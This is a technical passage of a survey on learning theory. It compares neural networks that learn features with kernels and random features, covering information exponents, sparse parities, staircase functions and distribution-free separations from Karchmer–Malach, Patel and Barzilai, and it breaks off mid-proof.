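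In practice, the gradient is an average over $n$ examples. Each entry has a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the errors in all $d$ entries form a random vector of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal has constant length, so the gradient points mostly along $\theta$ once $n$ is a moderate multiple of $d$. If the target is a ReLU minus its mean and $d=1{,}000$, the gradient from 10,000 examples has a cosine of about 0.89 with $\theta$.

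### What the random biases contribute

A unit that has aligned with $\theta$ computes roughly $\max(0,\,s_i z+b_i)$, where $z=\theta\cdot x$ and $s_i$ is the size of its weight along $\theta$. This function has a kink at $z=-b_i/s_i$. If every unit had its kink at the same point, the readout could only produce functions with one kink. Random biases $b_i$ put the kinks at different values of $z$, so the readout can combine the units into any piecewise linear function with those kinks.

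The largest gap between a hundred kinks placed at random between −3 and 3 is typically about 0.3. A straight line across that gap misses a smooth $g$ by at most $0.3^2/8\approx0.011$ times the largest second derivative of $g$. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, because training has already found the direction and reduced the problem to one variable. Random features work well for functions of one variable, so random biases are enough to provide the basis.

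The aligned units may still contain their initial random weights. In the update above, $w_i$ remains in the sum, and for Gaussian inputs $w_i\cdot x$ behaves like noise that is nearly independent of $z$. Averaging over many units with a similar learned part removes this noise but smooths the activation function. For example, suppose the activation is the error function erf, a smooth step from −1 to 1, and the learned part has size $\kappa$. The average over units is then

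$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\mathrm{erf}(\kappa z+\xi)\big]=\mathrm{erf}\big(\kappa z/\sqrt3\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the standard normal contribution of the leftover weights. With $\kappa=\sqrt3$ the smoothed units reproduce the target $\mathrm{erf}(z)$ exactly.

### One step against every kernel

This erf example comes from *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022), which analyzes one gradient step on the hidden layer, then fits the readout on fresh data by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The number of examples, the width and the dimension all grow in proportion. In that limit, random features, the NTK and a wide range of rotation-invariant kernels can't beat the best linear function of the input.

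The benefit of the gradient step depends on its size. A step that changes each weight by much less than its initial value improves on the initial random features, but the model still can't beat the best linear function. This improvement also shrinks to zero as the width grows relative to $d$. If the step is about as large as the initial weights, the model can learn some targets. When both the activation and the target are erf, the error is at most a constant times $d/n$.

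A linear function captures 91.4% of the mean square of $\mathrm{erf}(z)$, so the kernels' error in this example is at least 8.6%. The trained features remove most of that remaining error, so the gap is real but modest. The theorem also requires a bounded activation that suits the target, and Ba and colleagues expect that more than one gradient step is usually necessary.

The small step's update to the weight matrix is close to rank one, meaning that it changes all units along a single direction. If the step is large enough, one singular value of the updated matrix separates from the rest, and its singular vector partly aligns with $\theta$. The remaining singular values keep the distribution they had at initialization.

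### Polynomials of a few directions

A target may depend on several unknown directions instead of one, and is then called a multi-index model. Its linear part points every unit in the same direction, which leaves the others undiscovered. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, therefore subtract the best linear fit from the labels before training and rely on the next term in the gradient. For the loss used above it is

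$$-\,\frac{u_i}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,H\,w_i,\qquad H=\mathbb{E}_x[\nabla^2 y(x)],$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target, averaged over inputs. The target doesn't change along irrelevant directions, so $Hw_i$ always lies in the space of relevant ones. Different random $w_i$ give different vectors in that space, so the initial draw acts as a seed that spreads the units over all the relevant directions.

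This signal is weaker than the linear one. For a single-index target, $Hw_i$ is proportional to $(\theta\cdot w_i)\,\theta$, and its length is of order $1/\sqrt d$ because $w_i$ starts almost perpendicular to $\theta$. The sampling noise has length $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the signal is larger than the noise only when $n$ exceeds about $d^2$.

The training procedure takes one large step on the hidden weights, redraws the biases at random and then trains only the readout. The weight decay in that one step is strong enough to cancel the initial weights completely, so the trained matrix contains no random weight residue at all. What remains is a random-feature model in $r$ dimensions instead of $d$, where $r$ is the number of relevant directions. For a polynomial of degree $p$, the whole procedure needs on the order of

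$$d^2r+d\,r^p$$

examples and a width of about $r^p$, up to logarithms and a factor that measures how unevenly $H$ covers the relevant directions. Kernel methods in the same setting need about $d^p$ examples. With $d=1{,}000$, $r=2$ and $p=4$, the leading terms are two million and $10^{12}$. Both halves of this comparison concern the same targets, so it is a proper separation.

The guarantee requires $H$ to have rank $r$, which means that every relevant direction must show up in the average second derivatives. The degree-$p$ part of the polynomial may be hard to detect as long as a quadratic part gives its directions away. Damian and colleagues illustrated this in 10 dimensions with the target

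$$\tfrac12(x_1^2-1)+\tfrac{1}{4\sqrt3}(x_1^4-6x_1^2+3),$$

whose two terms each account for half of its mean square. Random features and the NTK fitted only the quadratic half, while the trained network's error above the label noise fell almost to zero, even with 100 units.

Features found this way also help with other targets that depend on the same directions. Once the network has trained on enough data to find the directions, retraining only the readout for a new polynomial of degree $p$ takes about $r^p$ examples, regardless of $d$. In a test, the network first learned a target with a quadratic part and then needed only a few examples to learn the cubic $x_1^3-3x_1$, whose Hermite expansion has no linear or quadratic term.

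### A frozen random layer under a trained one

The same mechanism can find nonlinear features if the network has another layer. In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) studied targets of the form $g(x^\top\! A x)$, where $A$ is an unknown matrix, so the relevant variable is a quadratic function of the input. The first layer of their network keeps its random initial weights and computes random features $h(x)$. They train the second layer from zero for one gradient step, then train only the readout.

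That step gives every active second-layer unit a weight vector proportional to the average of $y(x)\,h(x)$. On a new input $x'$, all of these units therefore respond to the same quantity,

$$\phi(x')\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[y(x)\;h(x)\cdot h(x')\big].$$

This is the target filtered by the random-feature kernel, which keeps the parts with large eigenvalues and suppresses the rest. For suitable $A$, the remaining part is approximately a multiple of $x^\top\! A x$. The second layer's random biases then place kinks along this new variable, just as they did for $\theta\cdot x$.

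The number of examples is of order $d^4$ for a polynomial $g$ of any fixed degree, whereas in earlier guarantees for two-layer networks and for the NTK, the exponent grew with the degree. Nichani and colleagues also prove that for some matrices $A$, a two-layer network needs superpolynomial width or weights even to approximate $\max(0,x^\top\! A x)$ closely. Both hidden layers of the three-layer network need width of order $d^4$, or $10^8$ for $d=100$. The network learns its features, but it still needs its frozen random weights, because the trained layer builds a useful variable by combining the random features they produce.

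### How weak the first signal can be

A linear part in the target gives a first gradient of constant size, and a quadratic part gives one of order $1/\sqrt d$. The pattern continues, and Hermite polynomials describe it exactly. The first four are

$$z,\qquad z^2-1,\qquad z^3-3z,\qquad z^4-6z^2+3,$$

and any two of them are perpendicular for a normal variable $z$. For unit vectors $w$ and $\theta$, the Hermite polynomials $\mathrm{He}_k$ satisfy

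$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{He}_k(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{He}_k(\theta\cdot x)\big]=k!\,(w\cdot\theta)^k.$$

Let $m=w\cdot\theta$ be the overlap between a unit's weight vector $w$ and the hidden direction $\theta$. The correlation between the unit's output and the target is a power series in $m$. Near $m=0$ the lowest nonconstant term determines how the correlation changes, so the slope that pushes $m$ upward is proportional to $m^{k-1}$, where $k\ge1$ is the lowest nonconstant degree in the target's Hermite expansion (assuming the activation contains that degree too). At initialization $m$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so this slope is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$.

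Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) named $k$ the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. Similar functions can have very different exponents. For example, $z^3$ has exponent 1 because it correlates with $z$, whereas $z^3-3z$ has exponent 3.

They analyzed stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and rescales the weight vector to length one after every step. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of $d$ examples when $k$ is 1 or 2, and $d^{k-1}$ when $k\ge3$. A rough calculation explains the exponent. With step size $\delta/d$, the signal raises $m$ by about $\delta m^{k-1}/d$ per example, while rescaling away the noise lowers it by about $\delta^2m/d$. Progress requires $\delta$ below about $m^{k-2}$, which is $d^{-(k-2)/2}$ at the start. Even then, the number of examples needed to leave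 the neighborhood of $m=0$ is about

$$\frac{d}{\delta\,m^{k-2}}\approx d\cdot d^{(k-2)/2}\cdot d^{(k-2)/2}=d^{k-1}.$$

Once the overlap $m$ reaches a constant such as 0.1, gradient descent needs only on the order of $d$ more examples to cover the remaining distance. So for $k\ge2$, the initial search uses nearly all the data. The loss hardly changes during this search, although the overlap is slowly growing.

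Gradient descent has only a small advantage over kernel methods when the target has a high information exponent. Kernel methods need about $d^3$ examples to learn $z^3-3z$, and one pass of gradient descent needs $d^2$, which is fewer by a factor of $d$. For $z^3$, gradient descent needs fewer examples by a factor of $d^2$.

### Using the same examples twice

The search is slow because on fresh data the gradient of the squared error depends on the labels only through averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$. Reusing examples removes this restriction. Take one unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ that starts at $w=0$, and apply two steps to the same example, ignoring the term for the network's own output. The first step gives $w=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$, and the second adds

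$$\eta\;y\;\sigma'\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\big)\;x.$$

The label now appears inside $\sigma'$, so the update contains higher powers of $y$ as well as $y$ itself. For $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $z\,y$ is zero, but the average of $z\,y^3$ is 324. The cubed label therefore has a component linear in $z$, which can move the weights toward $\theta$.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two gradient steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples are enough to find such directions. In simulations with $d=5{,}000$ and 15,000 examples per batch, a single ReLU unit reached a clear overlap with the hidden direction of $z^3-3z$ after two steps on the same batch. With a new batch at each step, the unit learned nothing, despite training on more data in total.

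Even functions are an exception. If $g(z)=g(-z)$, every power of the label is even and so has zero correlation with $z$. Dandi and colleagues show that no fixed number of steps on batches of this size finds the direction, and their simulations with $z^4-6z^2+3$ failed to find it with or without reusing batches.

In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) resolved this case by letting the number of steps grow with $d$. Any polynomial label has some power with information exponent 1 or 2, and exponent 2 adds only a logarithmic factor. They conclude that a two-layer network can learn any single-index polynomial of fixed degree from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Any method needs at least order $d$ examples, since $\theta$ has $d$ entries.

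The following table compares the number of examples each method needs as a function of $d$, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| $g(z)$ | Information exponent | Kernel methods | Each example used once | Examples reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^3$ | 1 | $d^3$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $d^2$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | $d$ |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $d^4$ | $d^3$ | $d$ |

The constants for reused examples grow exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. The algorithm is also somewhat artificial, because it uses each batch for exactly two steps, damps every pair of steps to stabilize training, gives different units different random activation functions, and trains the readout only afterward, again with random biases. But Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network of width 1,024 on $z^3-3z$. With reused data, the network reached a low test error with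 a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, while with fresh data it failed to find the direction even with far more examples.

Some functions that aren't polynomials stay hard under every transformation of the label. The generative exponent, $p_*$, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation can achieve. If $p_*\ge2$, Lee and colleagues' algorithm needs about $d^{\,p_*-1}$ examples.

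### Sparse parities

When the inputs have entries ±1 and the target is a parity of $k$ coordinates, entry $j$ of the first gradient is the correlation between the unit's on/off switch and the product of the target and $x_j$. This product is a parity of $k-1$ coordinates if $x_j$ is relevant, because $x_j$ cancels, and a parity of $k+1$ coordinates otherwise. A typical switch correlates more strongly with the shorter parity.

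For example, let the target be a parity of four out of 101 bits, and take a unit with equal weights and no bias, which is on when most of the bits are +1. Up to the common factor $u_i$, the four relevant entries of the gradient have size $4.0\times10^{-4}$, which is 32 times larger than the other 97, at $1.2\times10^{-5}$. A large step on the exact gradient therefore picks out the relevant bits, and five ReLU neurons applied to their sum can then represent the parity. A model with fixed features would need about two million of them to halve the average error over such parities.

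The saving in examples is smaller. It takes about three million fresh examples just to reduce the sampling noise in each entry to the size of the signal, while a kernel method needs about two million to guarantee an error of 1/2. As $d$ grows, a single step on fresh data needs on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples, a factor of $d$ fewer than a kernel method. Training for many steps on the same data can require far fewer, as in Ganguli and Constantinescu's parity experiments.

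In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of networks on sparse parities. The networks learned them in a number of steps that grew roughly as a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. The loss stayed flat for most of that time and then dropped abruptly. Barak and colleagues traced this pattern to the gap between relevant and irrelevant entries of the gradient, which lets the relevant weights grow steadily long before the error improves.

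### Staircases

Adding easier terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Compare

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

For the sum, a unit with tiny weights and a positive bias is always on at the start. The average of the target times $x_j$ is 1 for $j=1$ and 0 for every other coordinate, so the unit gains a weight on $x_1$.

Units with a suitable bias are now on only when $x_1=1$. The average of $x_1x_2\cdot x_2$ over those inputs, counting the others as zero, is 1/2, so these units acquire a weight on $x_2$. Some of them then switch on only when $x_1=x_2=1$. That switch has a correlation of 1/4 with $x_1x_2$, which is the gradient that the last term produces for $x_3$. Each term reveals one coordinate, and that coordinate makes the next term visible. (The network's own output also changes during training and removes terms it has already fitted, but the order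 in which the coordinates appear is the same.)

When the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the gradient for the weight on $x_1$ is the correlation between the unit's on/off switch and $x_2x_3$. This correlation is zero for a unit that is always on and only of order $1/d$ for a typical unit with random weights, and the target has no simpler term that would let gradient descent find one coordinate before the others.

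Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz turned this into a general condition. A function on ±1 inputs has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. In 2022 they proved that this property is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn a sparse function from order $d$ examples, each used once. In 2023 they extended the theory to functions that lack the property. A function's leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the sum above and 3 for $x_1x_2x_3$.

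Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, measure the difficulty of learning in terms of statistical queries. A statistical query learner never sees individual examples. It requests averages over the data and receives each one with an error of up to some tolerance. Difficulty is the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance. If the learner can request only averages of the label times a function of the input, as gradient descent on the squared error does with fresh data, this ratio is on the order of $d^k$ for a function with leap $k$. For $d=1{,}000$, that is about 1,000 for the sum and a billion for $x_1x_2x_3$.

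They also show how much depends on taking several steps. The four-variable staircase

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

costs order $d$ if each query can depend on earlier answers and order $d^4$ if the learner must choose all its queries in advance, which roughly corresponds to a single gradient step.

The leap also depends on the loss function. The sum of all products of three of four unknown coordinates has leap 3 under squared error, but only 1 under absolute error, whose gradient involves the labels nonlinearly. Reusing a batch has the same effect. Neither can help with a single parity, because the label takes only the values ±1, and any function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

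The initial weights matter too. Damian and colleagues point out that the 2022 result assumes the hidden weights start at zero. The product $x_1x_2$ lacks the merged-staircase property, but other work shows that two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of it from order $d$ examples.

### When the gradient carries almost no signal

If the parity may involve any subset of the coordinates, gradient descent fails for nearly the same reason that fixed features do. By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations of a unit's on/off switch with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most 1, so its correlation with a typical parity is about $2^{-d/2}$. For $d=100$ that is about $10^{-15}$, and every entry of the gradient is about that small. Networks that learn their features have an advantage only on targets whose structure makes the gradient larger than this.

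When the network's output is zero, each entry of the gradient is, up to sign, the correlation between the target and one of the NTK's features. If an entry is nonzero, that feature alone can predict the target slightly better than always predicting zero. Malach, Kamath and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related tangent kernel also has some advantage over predicting zero. The kernel's advantage may be minute even when gradient descent learns the target almost perfectly, because later steps amplify a signal that the kernel can use only once. They also constructed cases where no kernel does appreciably better than predicting zero, but these fall outside the theorem's conditions.

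Most evidence that parities are hard to learn comes from the statistical query model, where the errors in the answers to queries may be adversarial. The noise in real gradient descent comes from sampling and can be more benign. Gaussian elimination identifies a parity from roughly $d$ noiseless examples, and Abbe and Sandon built a network that can simulate an arbitrary algorithm when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which lets it learn parities. The network is impractical, but it shows that no lower bound on learning parities with stochastic gradient descent can hold for all architectures.

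*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves lower bounds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with its actual sampling noise and no rescaling of the weights. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to a unit's weight vector. If the average gradient is tiny, the vector follows something close to a random walk, which favors no direction. It gets longer, but its cosine with $\theta$ stays around $1/\sqrt d$.

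One of their targets is the wave $\sin(u\cdot x)$ with $\|u\|=\sqrt d$. Its information exponent of 1 would by itself suggest an easy problem, but its linear coefficient is $\sqrt d\,e^{-d/2}$, or about $2\times10^{-21}$ for $d=100$. For large enough $d$, a two-layer network of polynomial width makes practically no progress in $\exp(d^{1/3})$ steps, even if its own activation function is a sine. (For $d=1{,}000$ that is only about 22,000 steps, but the exponent 1/3 can be replaced by any number below 1/2.) The zigzag wave in Yehudai and Shamir's proof is a very similar function. Gradient descent can learn each of the neurons in that wave, but probably not the wave itself, so we can't judge the value of training from the wave's difficulty for random features.

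Barzilai and Shamir show that the information exponent $k$ does govern ordinary gradient descent when the target's steepness doesn't grow with $d$. Gradient descent then needs at least about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ examples, up to logarithms, which matches the earlier result for rescaled weights. For example, a product of $p$ smooth, bounded, mean-zero functions, each of a different hidden direction, has exponent $p$. The bound extends to deep networks whose first layer is linear, if the dimension is large compared with the width and rare examples don't dominate the gradients. These bounds assume fresh examples and a simplified loss that rewards correlation with the labels, so they don't contradict the results on reused data.

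Statistical query bounds can overestimate how hard a target is to learn. When the target copies one of $d$ input bits, the bound predicts that learning it takes computation polynomial in $d$, but stochastic gradient descent on a sparsely connected two-layer network finds the bit after about $\log d$ steps.

The inputs can also provide a signal. Suppose the target is a parity of an odd number of bits, and in half of the examples those bits are all equal. Then, however many bits the parity has, each of them has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and every other bit has none. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns sparse parities under certain distributions on which linear methods over fixed features fail. Damian and colleagues attribute the network's success to the unbalanced inputs, which bias the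 gradient toward the relevant bits.

Continuous-time gradient descent with rescaled weights can also fail to find $\theta$ when Gaussian inputs vary more in some directions than in others, according to work discussed in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun and colleagues, 2025). Adjusting the rescaling to the covariance of the inputs fixes this. Braun and colleagues obtained guarantees for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on such data.

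## Whether the advantage holds under every input distribution

The separations so far all assume a specific input distribution, usually Gaussian vectors, points on a sphere or uniform bits. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, lists 19 earlier papers that prove an advantage for learned features, and all of them make this kind of assumption. The assumption matters because the input distribution can supply the signal that gradient descent follows, as in the parity whose bits are often all equal.

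In distribution-free learning, a network and training procedure chosen in advance must reach a small error for every target in the class under every input distribution. This makes learning harder for both kinds of model. Gradient descent may be unable to detect the target's structure under some distributions, while a fixed list of features has to work for all of them.

### From gradient descent to random features

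In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) argue that the advantage of learned features largely disappears when learning must succeed under every input distribution. They consider a network with $p$ parameters and outputs between −1 and 1, trained for $T$ steps of mini-batch gradient descent. The algorithm clips each entry of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to a multiple of $c$. Each batch must contain at least on the order of $\log(Tp)/c^2$ examples, so that the sampling error is smaller than the rounding.

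Suppose that this procedure reaches a small squared error for every target under every distribution. Then for any prior distribution over the targets, the theorem promises a recipe for drawing

$$\mathrm{poly}(Tp/c^2)$$

random features with the following property. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of the targets, and under every input distribution, the best readout has an expected classification error of at most $\epsilon$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can be any positive constants.

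Some limit on precision is necessary. Abbe and colleagues showed that if the precision $c$ is less than $1/(8b)$, where $b$ is the batch size, gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination for parities.

The proof first replaces gradient descent with statistical queries. Each entry of each gradient is an average over the data, so a statistical query learner can imitate the training run by requesting $Tp$ averages with tolerance $c/8$.

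The number of queries then limits how varied the class can be. The statistical query dimension of a class is the largest $s$ for which the class contains $s$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/s$ under some input distribution. For parities on $d$ bits, it is $2^d$. A single query can detect only a few of these nearly uncorrelated functions, so when $s$ is large, a learner needs many queries or a fine tolerance. By a theorem of Blum and colleagues, the imitated training run can succeed only if $s$ is at most of order $Tp/c^2$.

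A class with small $s$ has a very simple kind of useful random feature, namely a random function from the class itself. Fix an input distribution and draw $s+1$ functions from the prior. By the definition of $s$, at least two of them have a correlation above $1/(s+1)$. A random pair therefore has such a correlation with probability at least

$$\frac{2}{s(s+1)}.$$

If one function of the pair is the target, the other predicts it slightly better than a coin flip. Karchmer and Malach reach a similar conclusion using communication complexity, with a weaker advantage of order $s^{-8}$. They extend the result from an average target to most targets by applying it to the prior restricted to the targets for which it supposedly fails.

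The last step uses boosting, which combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. AdaBoost repeatedly puts more weight on the examples that its current vote misclassifies, finds a predictor that does slightly better than chance on the reweighted examples, and adds it to the vote. With an advantage over chance of $s^{-8}$, it needs about $s^{16}$ predictors. Finding each one takes about $s^8$ random draws, for a total of $s^{24.01}$ features.

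The boosting step has a gap. The reweighted distributions depend on which examples the vote gets wrong, and therefore on the target. Karchmer and Malach draw each new feature to suit the current reweighting, so their features also depend on the target, but the theorem requires a feature distribution that doesn't depend on it. Drawing every feature from the original prior wouldn't solve this, because the argument for a weak feature applies only to an input distribution chosen before the target.

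The intermediate claim that about $s^{24.01}$ features are always enough is false as stated. For a counterexample, take $N$ points and $N$ lines, with about $\sqrt N$ points on each line and at most one point shared by any two lines. For each line, define a function that is +1 on a random subset of the line's points and −1 everywhere else. The statistical query dimension of this class stays below a constant however large $N$ is, by a theorem of Sherstov that Karchmer and Malach also use, so the claim would imply that a constant number of features is enough. But if the inputs all come from one line, that line's function is a random string of about $\sqrt N$ signs. The $N$ lines together have about $N^{3/2}$ random signs, while $r$ features can produce at most $2^{O(rN\log N)}$ different tables of signs. Matching most of the signs therefore takes at least on the order of $\sqrt N/\log N$ features.

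The theorem about gradient descent needs a different proof, but it may still be true, because a small $s$ is a weaker property than learnability by an algorithm that doesn't know the input distribution.

The earlier steps are sound, and they show why the usual separations don't carry over. Most lower bounds for fixed features come from counting targets that are nearly orthogonal under one distribution. If coarse-grained gradient descent learns a class under every distribution, the class can't contain more than about $Tp/c^2$ such targets, so counting them can't prove that the number of fixed features must be much larger than the number of steps and parameters needed for training.

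### The open problem and Patel's answer

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, posed this question for both statistical query learners and gradient descent on neural networks, as an invited open problem at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, state it precisely. If a learner with $Q$ queries of tolerance $\tau$ succeeds under every distribution, is the dimension complexity of the class at most a constant times $Q/\tau^2$? And if stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected ReLU network with $S$ parameters does so in $T$ steps, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times $TS$? Dimension complexity here is the exact measure, which allows no errors. VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, proved bounds of this kind only under extra assumptions,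 such as odd targets and very high accuracy.

The answer to the query version is no. Patel (2026) proved this in September in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, using a class of targets whose input is $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits each, or 1,000 bits for $m=10$. A conjunction on a block is a list of required bit values, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 17 is 0". Each target has one conjunction per block and outputs +1 if at least one holds and −1 otherwise.

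The lower bound on the dimension complexity comes from a theorem of Razborov and Sherstov. They studied the function $f(x,y)$ that is true when every block has a position where $x$ and $y$ are both 1. Its table of values, with a row for each $y$ and a column for each $x$, has sign-rank $2^{\Omega(m)}$. For a fixed $y$, the function is false exactly when, in some block, $x$ is 0 at every position where $y$ is 1. This condition is an OR of conjunctions, one per block, so every row of the table is a target in Patel's class with its signs flipped. The class therefore needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ fixed features.

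This bound is close to the truth. Let $v_i(x)$ be the number of requirements in the $i$-th conjunction that $x$ violates, and consider

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{1}{1+2m\,v_i(x)}-\frac12.$$

If some conjunction holds, its term equals 1 and the expression is positive. Otherwise each term is at most $1/(1+2m)$ and the expression is negative. Multiplying by all the denominators preserves the sign and gives a combination of products that use at most one bit from each block. There are $(m^2+1)^m$ such products, or about $10^{20}$ for $m=10$, so this many fixed features are enough to represent every target exactly.

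Patel's learner needs far fewer queries when $m$ is large. If the two labels are about equally common, some conjunction must hold on at least a fraction $1/(3m)$ of the inputs. The label is always +1 when that conjunction holds, so predicting +1 if it holds and −1 otherwise is right with probability at least $1/2+1/(5m)$. The conjunction doesn't match all the labels, because the other blocks also produce +1s. Patel therefore needs an agnostic learner, one that does nearly as well as the best conjunction even when no conjunction fits the data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren had recently found one that makes $2^{\tilde O(n^{1/3})}$ queries for $n$ bits, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. On a block of $m^2$ bits, that is $2^{\tilde O(m^{2/3})}$ queries. Boosting then reduces the error to 1%.

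Both numbers are larger than any polynomial in the input length. To make learning efficient, Patel applies the construction to only about $(\log n)^{9/2}$ of the $n$ bits. Learning then takes polynomially many queries, while the dimension complexity grows roughly like $n^{\sqrt{\log n}}$. Patel also notes that stronger separations were already known for learners that are told the input distribution.

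### A network that learns the same class

The algorithm in Patel's proof fits polynomials explicitly instead of training a network. In October, Barzilai showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. The network has $m$ groups of $J$ hidden neurons, and each group receives one block of the input. Each neuron receives every bit of its block and that bit's negation. These $2m^2$ inputs are called literals, and exactly $m^2$ of them are always active (equal to 1).

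The initial weights are independent Gaussians with a very small standard deviation, and the biases are spread evenly between $-2m^2$ and $2m^2$. Training has two stages:

- **Hidden layer.** The algorithm takes a single gradient step on one batch of examples. While computing the gradient, it adds independent Gaussian noise to each neuron's bias for each example, and it discards this noise afterward. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every hidden weight and bias moves by exactly 1, or not at all if its gradient is zero.
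- **Readout.** The algorithm freezes the hidden layer and trains the readout by stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples, which is a convex problem.

The settings depend on $m$ and the desired error $\epsilon$, but not on the target or the input distribution. Barzilai proves that the expected classification error is at most $\epsilon$ under every distribution and that the total training time is at most

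$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\epsilon))\big).$$

For a fixed $\epsilon$ this is $\exp(O(m^{2/3}\log^2m))$, compared with a dimension complexity of $2^{\Omega(m)}$. In terms of a time budget $R$, there is a class that the network learns within time $R$ but whose dimension complexity is at least

$$R^{\,\Omega((\log R)^{1/3})}.$$

The exponent grows with $R$, so no polynomial in the training time bounds the number of fixed features that exact representation needs.

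The result only matters when $m$ is above about $10^{31}$. Below that, each group has more neurons than the $(m^2+1)^m$ fixed features that represent every target exactly. The groups are this large because their width $J$ is $\exp(C_0^3\,m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\epsilon))$, and the proof takes the constant $C_0$ to be at least 960, so $C_0^3$ is almost a billion. A more careful proof could presumably make these constants much smaller.

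Barzilai's theorem also doesn't cover the precise version of the question about gradient descent, which concerns fully connected networks and ordinary stochastic gradient descent. His network has the division into blocks built in, and training updates its hidden layer with a single noisy sign step. He considers the algorithm natural enough to settle the original question, since theorists often use both two-stage training and injected noise. He leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without the noise can achieve something similar.

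### The counting neuron

The noise in the first stage gives different neurons different examples to learn from. If a neuron's bias is so negative that it would be off for every example without noise, the noise may by chance switch it on for only a few examples. Suppose that these examples, which form a set $U$, all have the label +1, and that the neuron's readout weight is positive.

The gradient then favors a larger weight on each literal that is active in at least one example in $U$, and it is exactly zero for the other literals. The sign step adds 1 to the first kind of weight and leaves the second kind alone. Let $z$ be the list of literals for a new input, $w_0$ the neuron's initial weights and $q(z)$ the number of active literals that were inactive throughout $U$. Since exactly $m^2$ literals are active, the learned part of the weights contributes $m^2-q(z)$. With all the constants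 collected in $b$, the trained neuron computes

$$\max\big(0,\;b-q(z)+w_0\cdot z\big).$$

The learned part of the neuron computes $q$, the number of bits on which all the examples in $U$ agree and the new input differs from them. If $U$ contains only one example, $q$ is the number of bits on which the new input differs from that example.

Suppose a block has four bits and its conjunction requires the first two to be 1. If $U$ consists of 1110 and 1101, the examples agree only on the first two bits, so $q$ equals the number of violated requirements. If $U$ instead consists of 1110 and 1111, the examples also agree on the third bit, so the input 1101 has $q=1$ even though it satisfies the conjunction.

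If every example in $U$ satisfies the conjunction, $q$ counts all violations and possibly some irrelevant differences. Barzilai shows that a small $U$ can limit these irrelevant differences. The construction starts with an empty $U$, for which $q$ is always $m^2$, and repeatedly adds an example from the batch that satisfies the conjunction but has $q$ above a cutoff $r$. Each addition removes more than $r$ literals from the count, so at most $2m^2/r$ additions are possible. When no such example remains, with high probability, almost all new inputs that satisfy the conjunction have $q\le r$.

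This argument works for any input distribution because the examples in $U$ come from the same distribution as the new inputs. The network is so wide that, for every small set of positive examples, the noise has switched on some neurons for exactly that set, so training involves no search for $U$.

An input with $q$ above the cutoff almost never satisfies the conjunction, but one with $q$ below it may or may not. To tell which inputs below the cutoff satisfy it, Barzilai uses a polynomial $P(z)$, adapted from Diakonikolas and colleagues, that equals 1 if the input violates no requirement and is close to zero if it violates between 1 and $r$. Its degree is about $\sqrt r\,\log(m/\epsilon)$. $P(z)$ can become huge when the input violates more than $r$ requirements, so the readout must output $P(z)$ when $q\le r$ and zero otherwise.

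The count alone can't provide this polynomial, since it doesn't reveal which literals caused the differences. The leftover initial weights can. They are so small that the term $\zeta=w_0\cdot z$ is at most 1/16 in size for the neurons in the construction. Barzilai combines neurons whose biases lie half a unit apart:

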